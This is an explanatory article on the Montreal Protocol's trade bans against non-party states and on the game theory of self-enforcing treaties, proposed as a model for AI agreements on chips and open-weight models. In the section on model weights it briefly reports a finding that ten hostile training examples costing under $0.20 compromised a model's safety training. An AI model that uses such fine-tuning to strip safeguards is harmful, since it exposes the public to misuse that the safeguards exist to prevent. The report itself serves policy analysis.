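# Trade measures against non-parties: the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI agreements

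## Why would a treaty restrict trade with countries that have not joined it?

Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. The treaty's members agreed to cut, and later end, their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out harmful ultraviolet radiation. They also agreed to stop trading those chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries that had not joined, a kind of rule known as a trade measure against non-parties. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined the Protocol, and game theorists treat its trade rule as the leading example of how a treaty can give countries a reason to join. Some people who want international agreements on artificial intelligence now propose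 a similar rule that would restrict trade in AI chips or access to AI services instead of CFCs.

### Consent and free riding

No parliament makes law for the world's governments. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for other treaties, a party is a state that has accepted a treaty's obligations and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a third state, or non-party. As de Anzizu (2023) explains in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a treaty places no duty on a non-party unless that state accepts the duty expressly and in writing. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that even a party can release itself by giving notice of withdrawal, and that no institution can make a state keep its promises.

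The ozone layer is a global public good: nobody can exclude a country from its protection, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. CFCs do the same damage to it wherever on Earth they escape, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, an organisation of mainly industrialised countries. So a country that gives up CFCs bears the cost alone but shares the benefit with the whole world. A country that goes on using them still enjoys the ozone that others have saved, which economists call free riding. Giving up CFCs looked expensive at the time. In 1987 American goods and services involving CFCs were worth $28 billion a year, and the industries concerned insisted that no affordable substitute existed.

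To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose that each of a hundred identical countries can give up CFCs at a cost of 10, and that each country that does so brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all of them act, each receives 100 and pays 10, so each is 90 better off than if none had acted. But a country that stays out while the other 99 act receives 99 and pays nothing, which leaves it 9 better off than if it had joined. That advantage is the same however many others join, because joining always costs a country 10 and returns it 1. If every government reasons this way, none acts and they all end up with zero. This is a prisoners' dilemma, which Barrett uses as a rough model of ozone protection, climate change and the overfishing of migratory tuna.

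Governments can free ride even when nearly all of them have joined a treaty, if the treaty requires little of them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which required no member to reduce its emissions. Only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia were outside it when the paper was published. It is harder to keep countries in a treaty that requires them to do something expensive.

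### How a restricted industry can move abroad

A country outside the treaty can free ride on the members' cuts and also partly undo them. Suppose the members halve their CFC production. CFCs become scarce and more expensive in the member countries, and a factory in a non-member country, which faces no limit, can fill the gap. A chemical company might close its plant at home and open one there, or an existing plant there might make more. Either way, the CFCs enter member countries, in drums or inside refrigerators. World output falls by less than the members' cut, and the non-member gains industry that the members gave up. This movement of a restricted activity from parties to non-parties is called leakage.

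Leakage also discourages governments from joining, because a country that accepts limits may lose business to countries that don't and get little environmental benefit in return. Barrett gives this worry as one reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions.

The OECD found very few documented cases of CFC producers relocating to escape the controls. It credited the treaty's wide membership, which the trade measures and other inducements had helped to bring about. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because large multinational companies had already signalled that ozone-depleting chemicals would be phased out. That would have made a new CFC plant abroad a doubtful investment even without a trade ban.

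### The two aims of a trade measure

A treaty cannot impose duties on countries that have not joined it, but it can govern how its members deal with them, including by restricting trade, and this requires only the members' consent. The OECD review identifies two aims behind the Montreal Protocol's trade measures: to discourage the controlled industries from moving to non-parties, a problem known as leakage, and to encourage every country to join. The measures are meant to serve the second aim by making it costly to stay out.

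The aims overlap, but a measure that achieves one may not achieve the other. Suppose that in the invented example an outsider earns an extra 5 by selling CFCs to the members. A measure that only stops leakage takes away the 5 and leaves the outsider with 99. That is still more than the 90 it would have as a member, so it stays out. To change its decision, the members have to impose a further loss of more than 9.

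Measures to prevent leakage also differ in design from measures to deter non-participation. Barrett describes how a climate treaty could prevent leakage. Importers would pay a border tax equal to the domestic price of emissions multiplied by the emissions released in making the product, and exporters would receive a matching rebate. Officials would have to calculate those emissions for each product, which is difficult. A measure meant to deter non-participation can be crude, because its purpose is to coerce, and ideally the threat works and nobody has to carry it out. But it has to be severe, and severe threats are harder to believe because a country that cuts off trade usually hurts itself too.

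The Montreal ban served both aims. It closed the members' markets to CFCs made outside. It also meant that non-parties would lose their supplies from members all at once, while parties could phase the chemicals out in stages. Non-parties could still trade with one another, but they lost a market each time a country joined, and theorists identify a tipping point beyond which every remaining country does better by joining.

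### Model weights and the single holdout

The corresponding worry about AI concerns a trained model's weights, which are much easier to move than a chemical plant. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as the numbers that define a model's behaviour by setting how much importance it gives to different parts of its input. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over a network, or it can publish them in a weight release, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, distinguishes a weight release from publishing a program's source code and from offering remote access, because users who have the weights no longer depend on the provider.

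A provider cannot control how people use a downloaded copy of its model. It cannot take any of the measures that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists for a model that the developer hosts: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, revoking an abuser's access, updating the safeguards or discontinuing the model. Hosting sites can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), determined users can still get a copy that somebody else has stored or reposted.

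The safeguards built into a model may not survive once it has been downloaded. Gomes describes an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. The attack worked on an open model and also on a closed one, through its developer's own customisation service. The difference is that a company hosting a model can shut the attacker's account and repair the damage.

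These facts explain why people who want international limits on AI worry about a single holdout, meaning a state that stays outside an agreement and could defeat its aim. Most non-parties are not holdouts. When the OECD published its review in 1997, 24 countries remained outside the Montreal Protocol. Together they had about 120 million people, and none of them produced or consumed the controlled chemicals in significant amounts, so the ozone layer could recover without them. But if 24 countries stayed outside an agreement to keep the weights of the most dangerous AI models unpublished, and one of them had a single capable developer, one release by that developer would put such a model within reach of people everywhere, including in the member countries.

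Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least restrained actor sets the outcome for everyone. Ozone protection depends instead on the sum of countries' efforts, so every country's cut helps a little and every refusal does harm in proportion to its size. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the weakest-link idea to unsafe AI development in general and compare it with disease control, where an outbreak in one place can cross every border. They also think parts of AI safety, such as common standards, depend on the sum of efforts. There they warn of "regulatory flight", the AI equivalent of leakage, in which developers move to places with lighter rules.

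Releasing model weights fits the weakest-link description well, but not perfectly. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware to run, and a model far behind the best is less of a threat to defenders who already have the better one. The length of the lag therefore matters a lot. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

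Most of the capable open-weight models that Hedlin surveys are Chinese, so an agreement on release would have little effect without China. Chinese releases have been steady, but the government's position is less clear. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

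### The case for open weights

Many people oppose preventing the release of model weights, or would prevent it only for a few models. Open weights let people run a model privately on their own machines and adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Researchers can reproduce one another's results, and independent auditors can examine the model itself. Open weights also make everyone less dependent on a few suppliers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* acknowledges all of these benefits and would rule out open release only for frontier models.

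The argument about dependence is strongest outside the rich countries. Research cited by Gomes found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres where companies rent out computing power, and that only 30 of those countries offer the processors that AI needs. A government elsewhere can download a smaller open model and adapt it on ordinary servers, or it can send its citizens' data to a foreign provider. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services, so regulators would see less than before.

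A common reply is that much of this does not require publishing the weights of the most powerful models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that outside evaluation and wider use are often possible through other forms of openness, or through smaller, less capable open models. This answers the argument about scrutiny better than the argument about independence, because a country that relies on access granted from abroad can lose that access.

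Not every company that keeps its own weights closed wants a general ban on open weights. In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive responded publicly in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wrote that his company had never advocated banning open weights. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify an exception, and who decides.

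Barrett holds that trade sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, not against countries that stay out of a treaty because they have no interest in the good it supplies. Ozone depletion harmed every country, so an outsider that kept making CFCs was clearly benefiting from other countries' cuts without making its own. A government that believes open-weight AI models benefit its people would not consider itself a free rider for staying out of a treaty that restricts them. It would see a trade ban as punishment for disagreeing. Whether the ban could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights is a separate question.

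## What exactly did the Montreal Protocol ban?

Article 4 of the Protocol governs trade with non-parties, the countries that have not joined the treaty. Each of the treaty's five amendments added to the article, and the current version, the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*, has separate provisions for seven groups of chemicals. The 1987 original covered five CFCs and three halons, bromine compounds used mainly to put out fires. It banned trade in the chemicals themselves, provided for a later ban on products containing them, and left open whether to ban goods made using them but not containing them.

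### Trade in the chemicals

Every party had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties as of 1 January 1990, a year after the Protocol took effect. The treaty set that date, so the ban needed no further vote, and it applied to any country that had not joined by then.

A ban on exports to non-parties followed on 1 January 1993. The current text imposes it on all parties, but according to the OECD review, the 1987 version imposed it only on developing-country parties. The industrialised parties, whose companies made almost all of the world's CFCs, could keep selling to non-parties. From 1993, however, those sales would count against the exporting country's own limit because of the way the Protocol measures a country's use of the chemicals.

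### Why the Protocol limits consumption as well as production

Each party has to keep within two limits, one on production and one on consumption. Consumption is a calculated figure:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Production excludes any amount the country destroys or turns into another chemical. The calculation weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone, so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 of a tonne of CFC-11. The limit applies to the weighted total for a group of similar chemicals, so a country can first give up the ones that are easiest to replace.

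The European Community wanted to limit production alone. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April negotiating session in Geneva, the Community argued that substances can't be emitted unless they are produced, that a shrinking supply would push all users towards substitutes through the market, and that a production limit would be easier to enforce. The United States and most other delegations preferred a formula that took account of imports and exports.

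Robert Reinstein, a trade official who negotiated this part of the treaty for the United States, thought the European proposal would give Europe a commercial advantage. In an oral history for ADST, which collects American diplomats' memories, he recalled that the Community exported about 40 per cent of the CFCs it made. If the treaty limited only production, European companies could keep supplying their customers at home by exporting less, and the importing countries would face the shortage.

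Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, exports 40 and uses the other 60. If a treaty halved only its production, the country could end its exports and keep all 50 remaining tonnes. Its own users would lose a sixth of their supply, and its foreign customers would lose all of theirs. If the treaty halved only its consumption, the country could use just 30 tonnes but still make 100 and sell 70 to countries without limits. Under both limits it may make 50 tonnes and use 30, so if it makes the full 50 it has to export 20, and users at home and customers abroad each lose half their supply.

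Reinstein remembered working out this double limit with a friend from the European Commission over dinner. Both had instructions to hold out for their own side's formula, so they got a Swedish delegate to propose the double limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency kept objecting until the final session in Montreal in September 1987.

The formula also discouraged exports to non-parties without banning them. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract those exports when it calculated its consumption. If 10 of the 20 exported tonnes in the example went to a non-party, the country's calculated consumption would be 40 tonnes, which is 10 over its limit, even though its own people had used only 30. To make that sale legally, it would have to cut domestic use by 10 tonnes. The OECD describes this as a way to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join.

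In the London Amendment of 1990, governments replaced the partial export ban with one that covered every party. The UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives 10 August 1992 as the date the amendment took effect, so for countries that had ratified it by the end of that year, the stricter rule applied before the weaker one was due to start.

### Products that contain the chemicals

Reinstein explained that the treaty had to cover products because a ban on CFCs in drums would not have stopped a non-party from selling them inside refrigerators, for example. Refrigerators of the time contained CFCs in the cooling circuit and the foam insulation. The substitutes were more expensive and slightly less efficient, so a manufacturer in a party country would have had higher costs than a competitor in a country with no limits, and could have lost its home market.

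Negotiators had to distinguish bulk chemicals from products containing them. In May 1987, UNEP's *Proposed Trade Annex by the US Delegation* (1987) proposed counting an article as a bulk chemical if the buyer was paying for the chemical itself, or if the chemical made up more than 25 per cent of the article's volume or weight. Articles that merely relied on one of the chemicals in their function or design would count as products containing it.

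The treaty itself left the choice of products for later. The parties had to draw up a list, and within a year of its taking effect they had to ban imports of the listed products from non-parties. A party that formally objected to the list did not have to apply it. The list became Annex D of the Protocol and took effect in May 1992, so the import bans were due by May 1993. It has six groups:

- air conditioners for cars and trucks
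- refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps for homes and businesses
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which are ingredients for making foam

Amendments called for similar lists for some of the chemicals that governments added later, but the parties never drew them up. According to the OECD, this was because the chemicals themselves were due to be phased out before the product bans could have started, and because the main producing countries had joined by then, so the bans would have protected the ozone layer too little to justify the effort.

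### Goods made with the chemicals

Some products were also made with CFCs but did not contain them. Electronics factories washed semiconductor chips in CFCs because water leaves a residue that stops a chip from working properly. Food companies used CFCs for flash freezing. Article 4 did not ban trade in such goods, but it required the parties to decide within five years whether a ban or restriction was feasible and, if it was, to draw up another list of goods.

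This was potentially the widest of the trade measures, since a country might export few refrigerators but many electronic goods. Reinstein said the trade rules were meant to show countries such as South Korea, which was industrialising quickly and had not come to the negotiations, that they would not profit from staying out.

The parties' Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of government and industry experts, studied the idea in 1993 and advised against it. A laboratory could find traces of the chemicals in some goods, but only at great expense, and no test would find anything in others, including electronics cleaned with CFCs. The range of goods was also huge, and each contributed very little to ozone loss. The panel concluded that the cost of detection greatly outweighed the benefit.

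Without a test, a customs officer could not have told which of two identical circuit boards came from a factory that used CFCs. Governments would have had to trust the exporter's paperwork or inspect factories in countries that had not accepted the treaty. They could have banned all electronics from non-parties, but that would have punished manufacturers who had already stopped using CFCs.

The parties accepted the panel's advice at their 1993 meeting in Bangkok. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they declared a ban or restriction "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the question at regular intervals. They have never imposed either. From 1987 to 1993, however, electronics exporters outside the treaty could not be sure that the parties would not do so, and this possibility may have had some value as a threat.

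### Technology and subsidies

Cutting off a country's supply of CFCs can backfire if the country responds by building its own factory. Article 4 therefore also covers exports of technology, though less strictly than exports of chemicals.

Under paragraph 5, parties undertake to discourage, "to the fullest practicable extent", the export to non-parties of technology for producing or using the chemicals. A February 1987 draft in UNEP's *Report of the Sub-Group on Trade Issues* (1987) gave three options in brackets, "ban", "restrict" and "discourage", and governments chose the weakest. If a chemical company wanted to sell a CFC plant to a non-party without government support, its government had to discourage the sale but did not have to forbid it.

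Paragraph 6 is firmer and bars parties from giving new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports of products, equipment, whole plants or technology that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. The word "new", which was not in the February draft, protects support that governments had already promised.

Paragraph 7 exempts anything that helps contain, recover, recycle or destroy the chemicals, or develop alternatives. A non-party could therefore still use a foreign government's support to buy the equipment it needed to give up CFCs.

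### Outsiders that comply

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets parties trade with a non-party as if it were a member, in both the chemicals and the listed products, if it follows the Protocol's rules. A meeting of the parties must first determine that the country fully complies with the limits on production and consumption, and the country must supply data to show it. The country must also comply with Article 4, which means cutting off this trade with other non-parties. That condition stops CFCs made elsewhere from reaching members through an exempted country.

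The idea of exempting non-parties that complied came from trade law, which limits discrimination between countries. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the February session in Vienna notes that several experts saw no discrimination if these countries were free of the restrictions. Reinstein gave the same reason for including the exemption.

Colombia, the first example, had not yet joined in November 1992, when the export ban was about to begin. The parties found it in full compliance based on data it had submitted, and UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted it, starting on 1 January 1993, until the Protocol took effect for it. Reinstein remembered Colombia as restricting its use only "to some degree", a lower standard than the decision's. Because he spoke many years afterwards and called the exemption a minor point, the decision is better evidence of what the parties found.

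Because of the exemption, a government that was willing to give up CFCs but disliked joining treaties faced no penalty. The trade measures therefore pressured it to comply, and only indirectly to join.

### Parties that reject an amendment

The original Protocol required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons. Governments later made it much stricter through adjustments and amendments. An adjustment tightens the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and it binds every party six months after a meeting adopts it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A country could therefore join the Protocol, accept limits on the first eight chemicals and refuse limits on all the others.

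Paragraph 9 penalizes a country that belongs to the Protocol but has not accepted the current limits on a particular chemical. The other parties must treat it as a non-party for that chemical and as a party for everything else. In 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment and only 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992.

| Chemicals | Agreement that set the trade ban | Import ban begins | Export ban begins |
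|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | Original Protocol, 1987 | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | London Amendment, 1990 | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HBFCs (bromine compounds with no identified uses) | Copenhagen Amendment, 1992 | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide (a pesticide) | Montreal Amendment, 1997 | Within a year of the amendment taking effect | A year after the amendment took effect |
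| HCFCs | Beijing Amendment, 1999 | January 2004 | January 2004 |
| HFCs | Kigali Amendment, 2016 | January 2033 | January 2033 |

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are an example of this rule. They do at most about a ninth as much damage to ozone per tonne as CFC-11, and industry used them as substitutes for CFCs, so governments at first controlled them less strictly. The Copenhagen Amendment limited their consumption but not their production, and it did not ban trade in them with non-parties. In 1993 the parties, in UNEP's *Decision V/20*, asked their technical panel to assess the feasibility and implications of extending the trade measures to HCFCs and methyl bromide. The Beijing Amendment banned trade in HCFCs with non-parties from 1 January 2004.

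It was unclear who counted as a non-party. Paragraph 9 refers to control measures "in effect", and developing countries' HCFC limits were not due to take effect until 2016. The parties agreed in 2003 that a developing country would not count as a non-party for HCFCs before its limits began. They later brought those limits forward to 2013, so developing countries could count as non-parties for HCFCs from that year.

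Some governments were still late to ratify, and the parties used the exemption in paragraph 8 to keep trade open with them. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions granting exemptions under the Beijing Amendment to Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan in 2005, and to Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua in 2012. All of these countries had joined the Protocol itself long before. Belgium, for example, was already a full member for CFCs but needed the same kind of exemption for HCFCs that Colombia had once needed for all controlled substances.

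The newest ban, on trading hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) with non-parties, has not started. HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed to reduce them in the Kigali Amendment. Under Article 4, the ban begins "upon entry into force of this paragraph". The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019, but its trade provisions take effect on 1 January 2033, provided that at least 70 parties have ratified, according to the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024).

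That condition is no longer in doubt. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note from July, counted 173 ratifications among the Protocol's 198 parties. Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine were among the countries still outside in the autumn of 2026, and they have about six years before they lose HFC trade with the countries that have ratified. The timetable for reductions may explain the long delay. The slowest group is made up of ten countries in the Middle East and South Asia where very high temperatures make some substitutes work less well, and it does not have to freeze its consumption until 2028. A ban before then would have taken effect while some parties had no limits of their own.

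### Which aim mattered more to the negotiators?

The negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of the trade measures. Some believed it was to bring in as many countries as possible. Others thought the measures were meant mainly to keep the CFC industry from moving to non-parties, and that wider membership was a side effect.

The earliest records fit the second view better. When Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the February 1987 session, asked about sanctions, most experts stressed the need to restrict imports from non-parties and to discourage capital and factories from moving outside the treaty's area. Lang himself spoke of outsiders who might seek advantages over the parties. The European Community, which was resisting American demands on other points, already supported a total ban on imports from non-parties. The draft article from that session bans imports of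 the chemicals but does not cover exports to non-parties. The experts agreed only that exports deserved more discussion.

By April the United States was also talking about membership. Its delegate said he wanted a treaty that as many states as possible would join and that would make it "unprofitable" for a country to refuse its share of responsibility. In Montreal in September, Reinstein argued for trade measures on the chemicals, on products containing them and on goods made with them. He and the Nordic countries' Finnish chief negotiator disagreed, so the chairman sent them to settle it over lunch, where delegates from several European governments joined them. Reinstein described the outcome as a ban on trade in the chemicals, a list of products to follow and a feasibility study for goods made with the chemicals. The February draft already had much the same structure, so the lunch probably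 settled only how strict each part would be.

Reinstein's own account of the purpose combines the two aims. He wanted to signal that countries would gain nothing commercially by staying out and taking market share from those that had accepted limits. He was a trade official, and he worked on these articles while the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, spent most of his time on target dates and percentages. It is not surprising that Reinstein remembered the measures in terms of markets.

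The provisions are better evidence of the trade bans' purpose than anyone's memory. Banning imports from non-parties removes the reason to move a factory abroad, whether or not another country ever joins. Banning exports to non-parties doesn't remove that reason and could even encourage new factories there, so it makes sense mainly as pressure on countries that need the chemicals and cannot make them. The export ban was missing from the first draft, applied only to developing-country parties in the 1987 treaty, and applied to all parties after 1990. Stopping industry from moving seems to have been the first aim, and governments gave more weight to membership as the treaty developed.

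## How can a threat to cut trade make a treaty enforce itself?

Economists usually find that very few countries would join a treaty that limited CFCs, as the Montreal Protocol did, but had no trade measures or other penalty for staying out. The threat of losing trade can persuade more countries to join, but only if an outsider would be hurt more by losing the trade than it gains by free riding, and only if it believes that the members would carry out the threat.

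### A treaty with no penalty

Since nobody can force a state to join a treaty or stay in one, Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what kind of agreement would hold together on its members' self-interest alone. Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, took up the same question. Economists borrowed their test from the study of cartels, in which companies agree to keep prices high although each could gain by leaving and undercutting the rest. An agreement is stable, or self-enforcing, if it meets two conditions:

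- no member would do better by leaving while the other members stay
- no outsider would do better by joining

If all countries are identical, and P(s) and Q(s) are the payoffs to a member and to an outsider when the treaty has s members, the conditions are:

P(s) ≥ Q(s − 1)

Q(s) ≥ P(s + 1)

A treaty does not enforce itself just by leaving its members better off than they would be without one. A chapter from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives Barrett's example of ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 10 to every country. The cut costs that country 0.125 times the square of the amount, so each further unit costs more than the last. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself, which is always 40 units.

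| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit to a member | Net benefit to an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Once two countries have formed a treaty, a third gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and the FAO chapter assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain. A treaty of all ten would be far better for everyone, but it would not last, because a country would get 32,600 by leaving and only 20,000 by staying.

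Even this treaty contains a mild punishment for leaving. Members take one another's interests into account, so when one leaves, the others have one country fewer to consider and cut their pollution less. A country that leaves the three-member treaty saves 1,600 in costs but loses the same amount because total cuts fall by 160 units. A country that leaves the ten-member treaty saves 19,800 and loses only 7,200.

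Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, shows why the limit is three members in models of this type. When a country leaves a treaty with m members, it saves a net amount proportional to (m − 1)²/2 by cutting less itself, and loses an amount proportional to m − 1 because the others also cut less. The saving exceeds the loss when m is greater than three. The damage from pollution and the cost of cutting it affect the saving and the loss equally, so they don't change the limit.

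Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the limit on membership can be anywhere from no countries to all of them. According to the FAO chapter, though, when many countries are involved, a treaty attracts a large membership only if cooperation would achieve very little more than countries acting alone. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing agreements can do little when many countries share a resource.

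That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the number of treaties that have more than a hundred members. One explanation is that many of those treaties require little, like the 1992 climate convention. Another is that the models make leaving look too easy. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens 1997) contrasts the pessimistic view with a rival theory in which all countries can form a stable treaty. Whether a country stays depends largely on what it expects to happen if it leaves. If it expects the treaty to collapse, it stays, because it would get 20,000 by staying and 3,800 by leaving. But the other nine would get 16,600 each by carrying on without it and 3,800 by giving up, so it has good reason to doubt that the treaty would collapse.

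Repeated dealings between countries do not solve the problem either. In theory, patient countries can sustain full cooperation by threatening to pollute more in future if others free ride. Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. After a country has broken the agreement, the others would hurt themselves by polluting more, so they would all prefer to strike a new deal. In a model that allows renegotiation, full cooperation may be impossible with three or more countries.

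### Adding something that members can withhold

Countries outside an ozone treaty still benefit from the ozone layer, but the treaty's members can withhold other benefits from them. In *International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) suggest linking environmental cooperation to cooperation whose benefits go mostly to participants. Their example is joint work on technology, which can give participants an advantage over outsiders if the results do not spread too easily.

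Trade has the same property, and cooperation on trade is easier to enforce than cooperation on a public good. If one country raises tariffs against another, the injured country can raise its own tariffs against that country alone. But a country that resumed using CFCs to punish a free rider would harm the whole world, including itself.

In a 1997 paper, *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett showed that a credible threat to restrict trade with outsiders can sustain full cooperation in an environmental treaty. If every country joins, the members have nobody left to punish and no trade is lost. In a later article, Barrett concluded more generally that a trade sanction that works well never needs to be used. A lack of sanctions is therefore poor evidence that the threat made no difference.

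### The linked game

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, set out the logic in a model of N identical countries that all trade with one another. Each country's payoff from trading with any one partner depends on their tariffs:

- b if neither imposes a tariff
- c if both do
- a for a country that imposes a tariff when its partner does not, and d for that partner

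The values run from a (highest) to d (lowest). Each country also decides whether to contribute to a public good. Each contribution is worth β to every country, including the contributor, and a country that does not contribute keeps α, which is larger than β. Free riding is therefore worth α − β, however many others contribute. In the earlier example of a hundred countries giving up CFCs, α was 10 and β was 1, so free riding was worth 9.

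Linkage makes trade conditional on contributing. Members contribute, trade freely with one another and impose tariffs on outsiders. Outsiders do not contribute, and for the moment suppose that they leave their own markets open. If k other countries are members, the payoffs are:

joining = β(k + 1) + bk + a(N − k − 1)

staying out = α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + dk

The two are equal when

k = [(α − β) − (a − b)(N − 1)] / [(b − d) − (a − b)]

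Two comparisons determine what happens on either side of that point. A country that joins when nobody else has joined can impose tariffs on everyone, which is worth (a − b)(N − 1) to it. It gains if that is more than α − β. A country that joins when all the others are already members escapes everyone's tariffs, which is worth (b − d)(N − 1) to it. It also gains if that is more than α − β. The combinations of these outcomes produce four different games.

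| Game | A country that joins alone | The last country to join | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | Loses | Loses | Nobody |
| Chicken | Gains | Loses | Some countries |
| Coordination | Loses | Gains | Everybody or nobody |
| Cooperation | Gains | Gains | Everybody |

In the prisoners' dilemma, the tariffs are too weak to outweigh the gains from free riding, so linking the two issues achieves nothing. In the cooperation game, the tariffs are strong enough that countries join one at a time, whatever the others do. The game of chicken arises when a country gains more by imposing tariffs than it loses by facing them. Early members do well because they can tax many outsiders, but each new member leaves fewer outsiders to tax, and membership stops growing before every country has joined.

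The coordination game is most relevant to Montreal. In this game, a country does better by joining only if enough others have joined. The tipping point is the value of k at which joining and staying out have equal payoffs. Above it, every remaining country does better by joining. If membership falls below it, members do better by leaving, and the treaty collapses.

### What changes if outsiders retaliate

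A country facing tariffs is unlikely to leave its own market open. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model it always does better by imposing tariffs in return, because c is greater than d, so a promise not to retaliate would not be credible. The economist William Nordhaus relied on such a promise in his well-known 2015 proposal for a "climate club". If outsiders do retaliate, the payoffs become:

joining = β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − k − 1)

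staying out = α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + ck

and the tipping point is

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β) / 2(b − c)

A country that joins gains free trade with the k members but loses it with the outsiders. If there are three members and one other outsider, it gains three open markets and loses one, a net gain of two. The country is better off joining once this net gain, multiplied by b − c, is greater than α − β. Montreal's members faced a similar trade-off, because they had to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out.

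Retaliation rules out the games of chicken and cooperation, because a country that joins alone now starts a trade war with every other country and always loses. The result is a prisoners' dilemma, in which nobody joins, if free trade with all the other countries is worth less than free riding, and a coordination game if it is worth more.

Barrett and Dannenberg chose numbers for a five-player version and tested it on students. They set α at 5, β at 2 and c at 0, so free riding was worth 3. In a low-stakes version free trade with each partner was worth 1, and in a high-stakes version it was worth 3. The payoffs already allow for retaliation:

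| Other members (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes: joining (2 + 3k) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Low stakes: staying out (9 + k) | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| High stakes: joining (2 + 5k) | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| High stakes: staying out (17 − k) | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

In the low-stakes version, the tipping point is 3.5 other members, so joining is better only when all four others are already in, and then by just one point. In the high-stakes version, it is 2.5, so three others are enough. Each new member gives an outsider 2 more of the public good, but the outsider also loses 1 in trade in the low-stakes version and 3 in the high-stakes version. As the treaty grows, the payoff from staying out therefore rises in the low-stakes version and falls in the high-stakes one.

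Retaliation causes much of the difficulty. Suppose outsiders in the low-stakes version kept their markets open, with invented values of 1.5 for a country whose tariff goes unanswered and −0.25 for its partner. The tipping point would fall from 3.5 to about 1.3, so two other members would be enough to bring in the rest.

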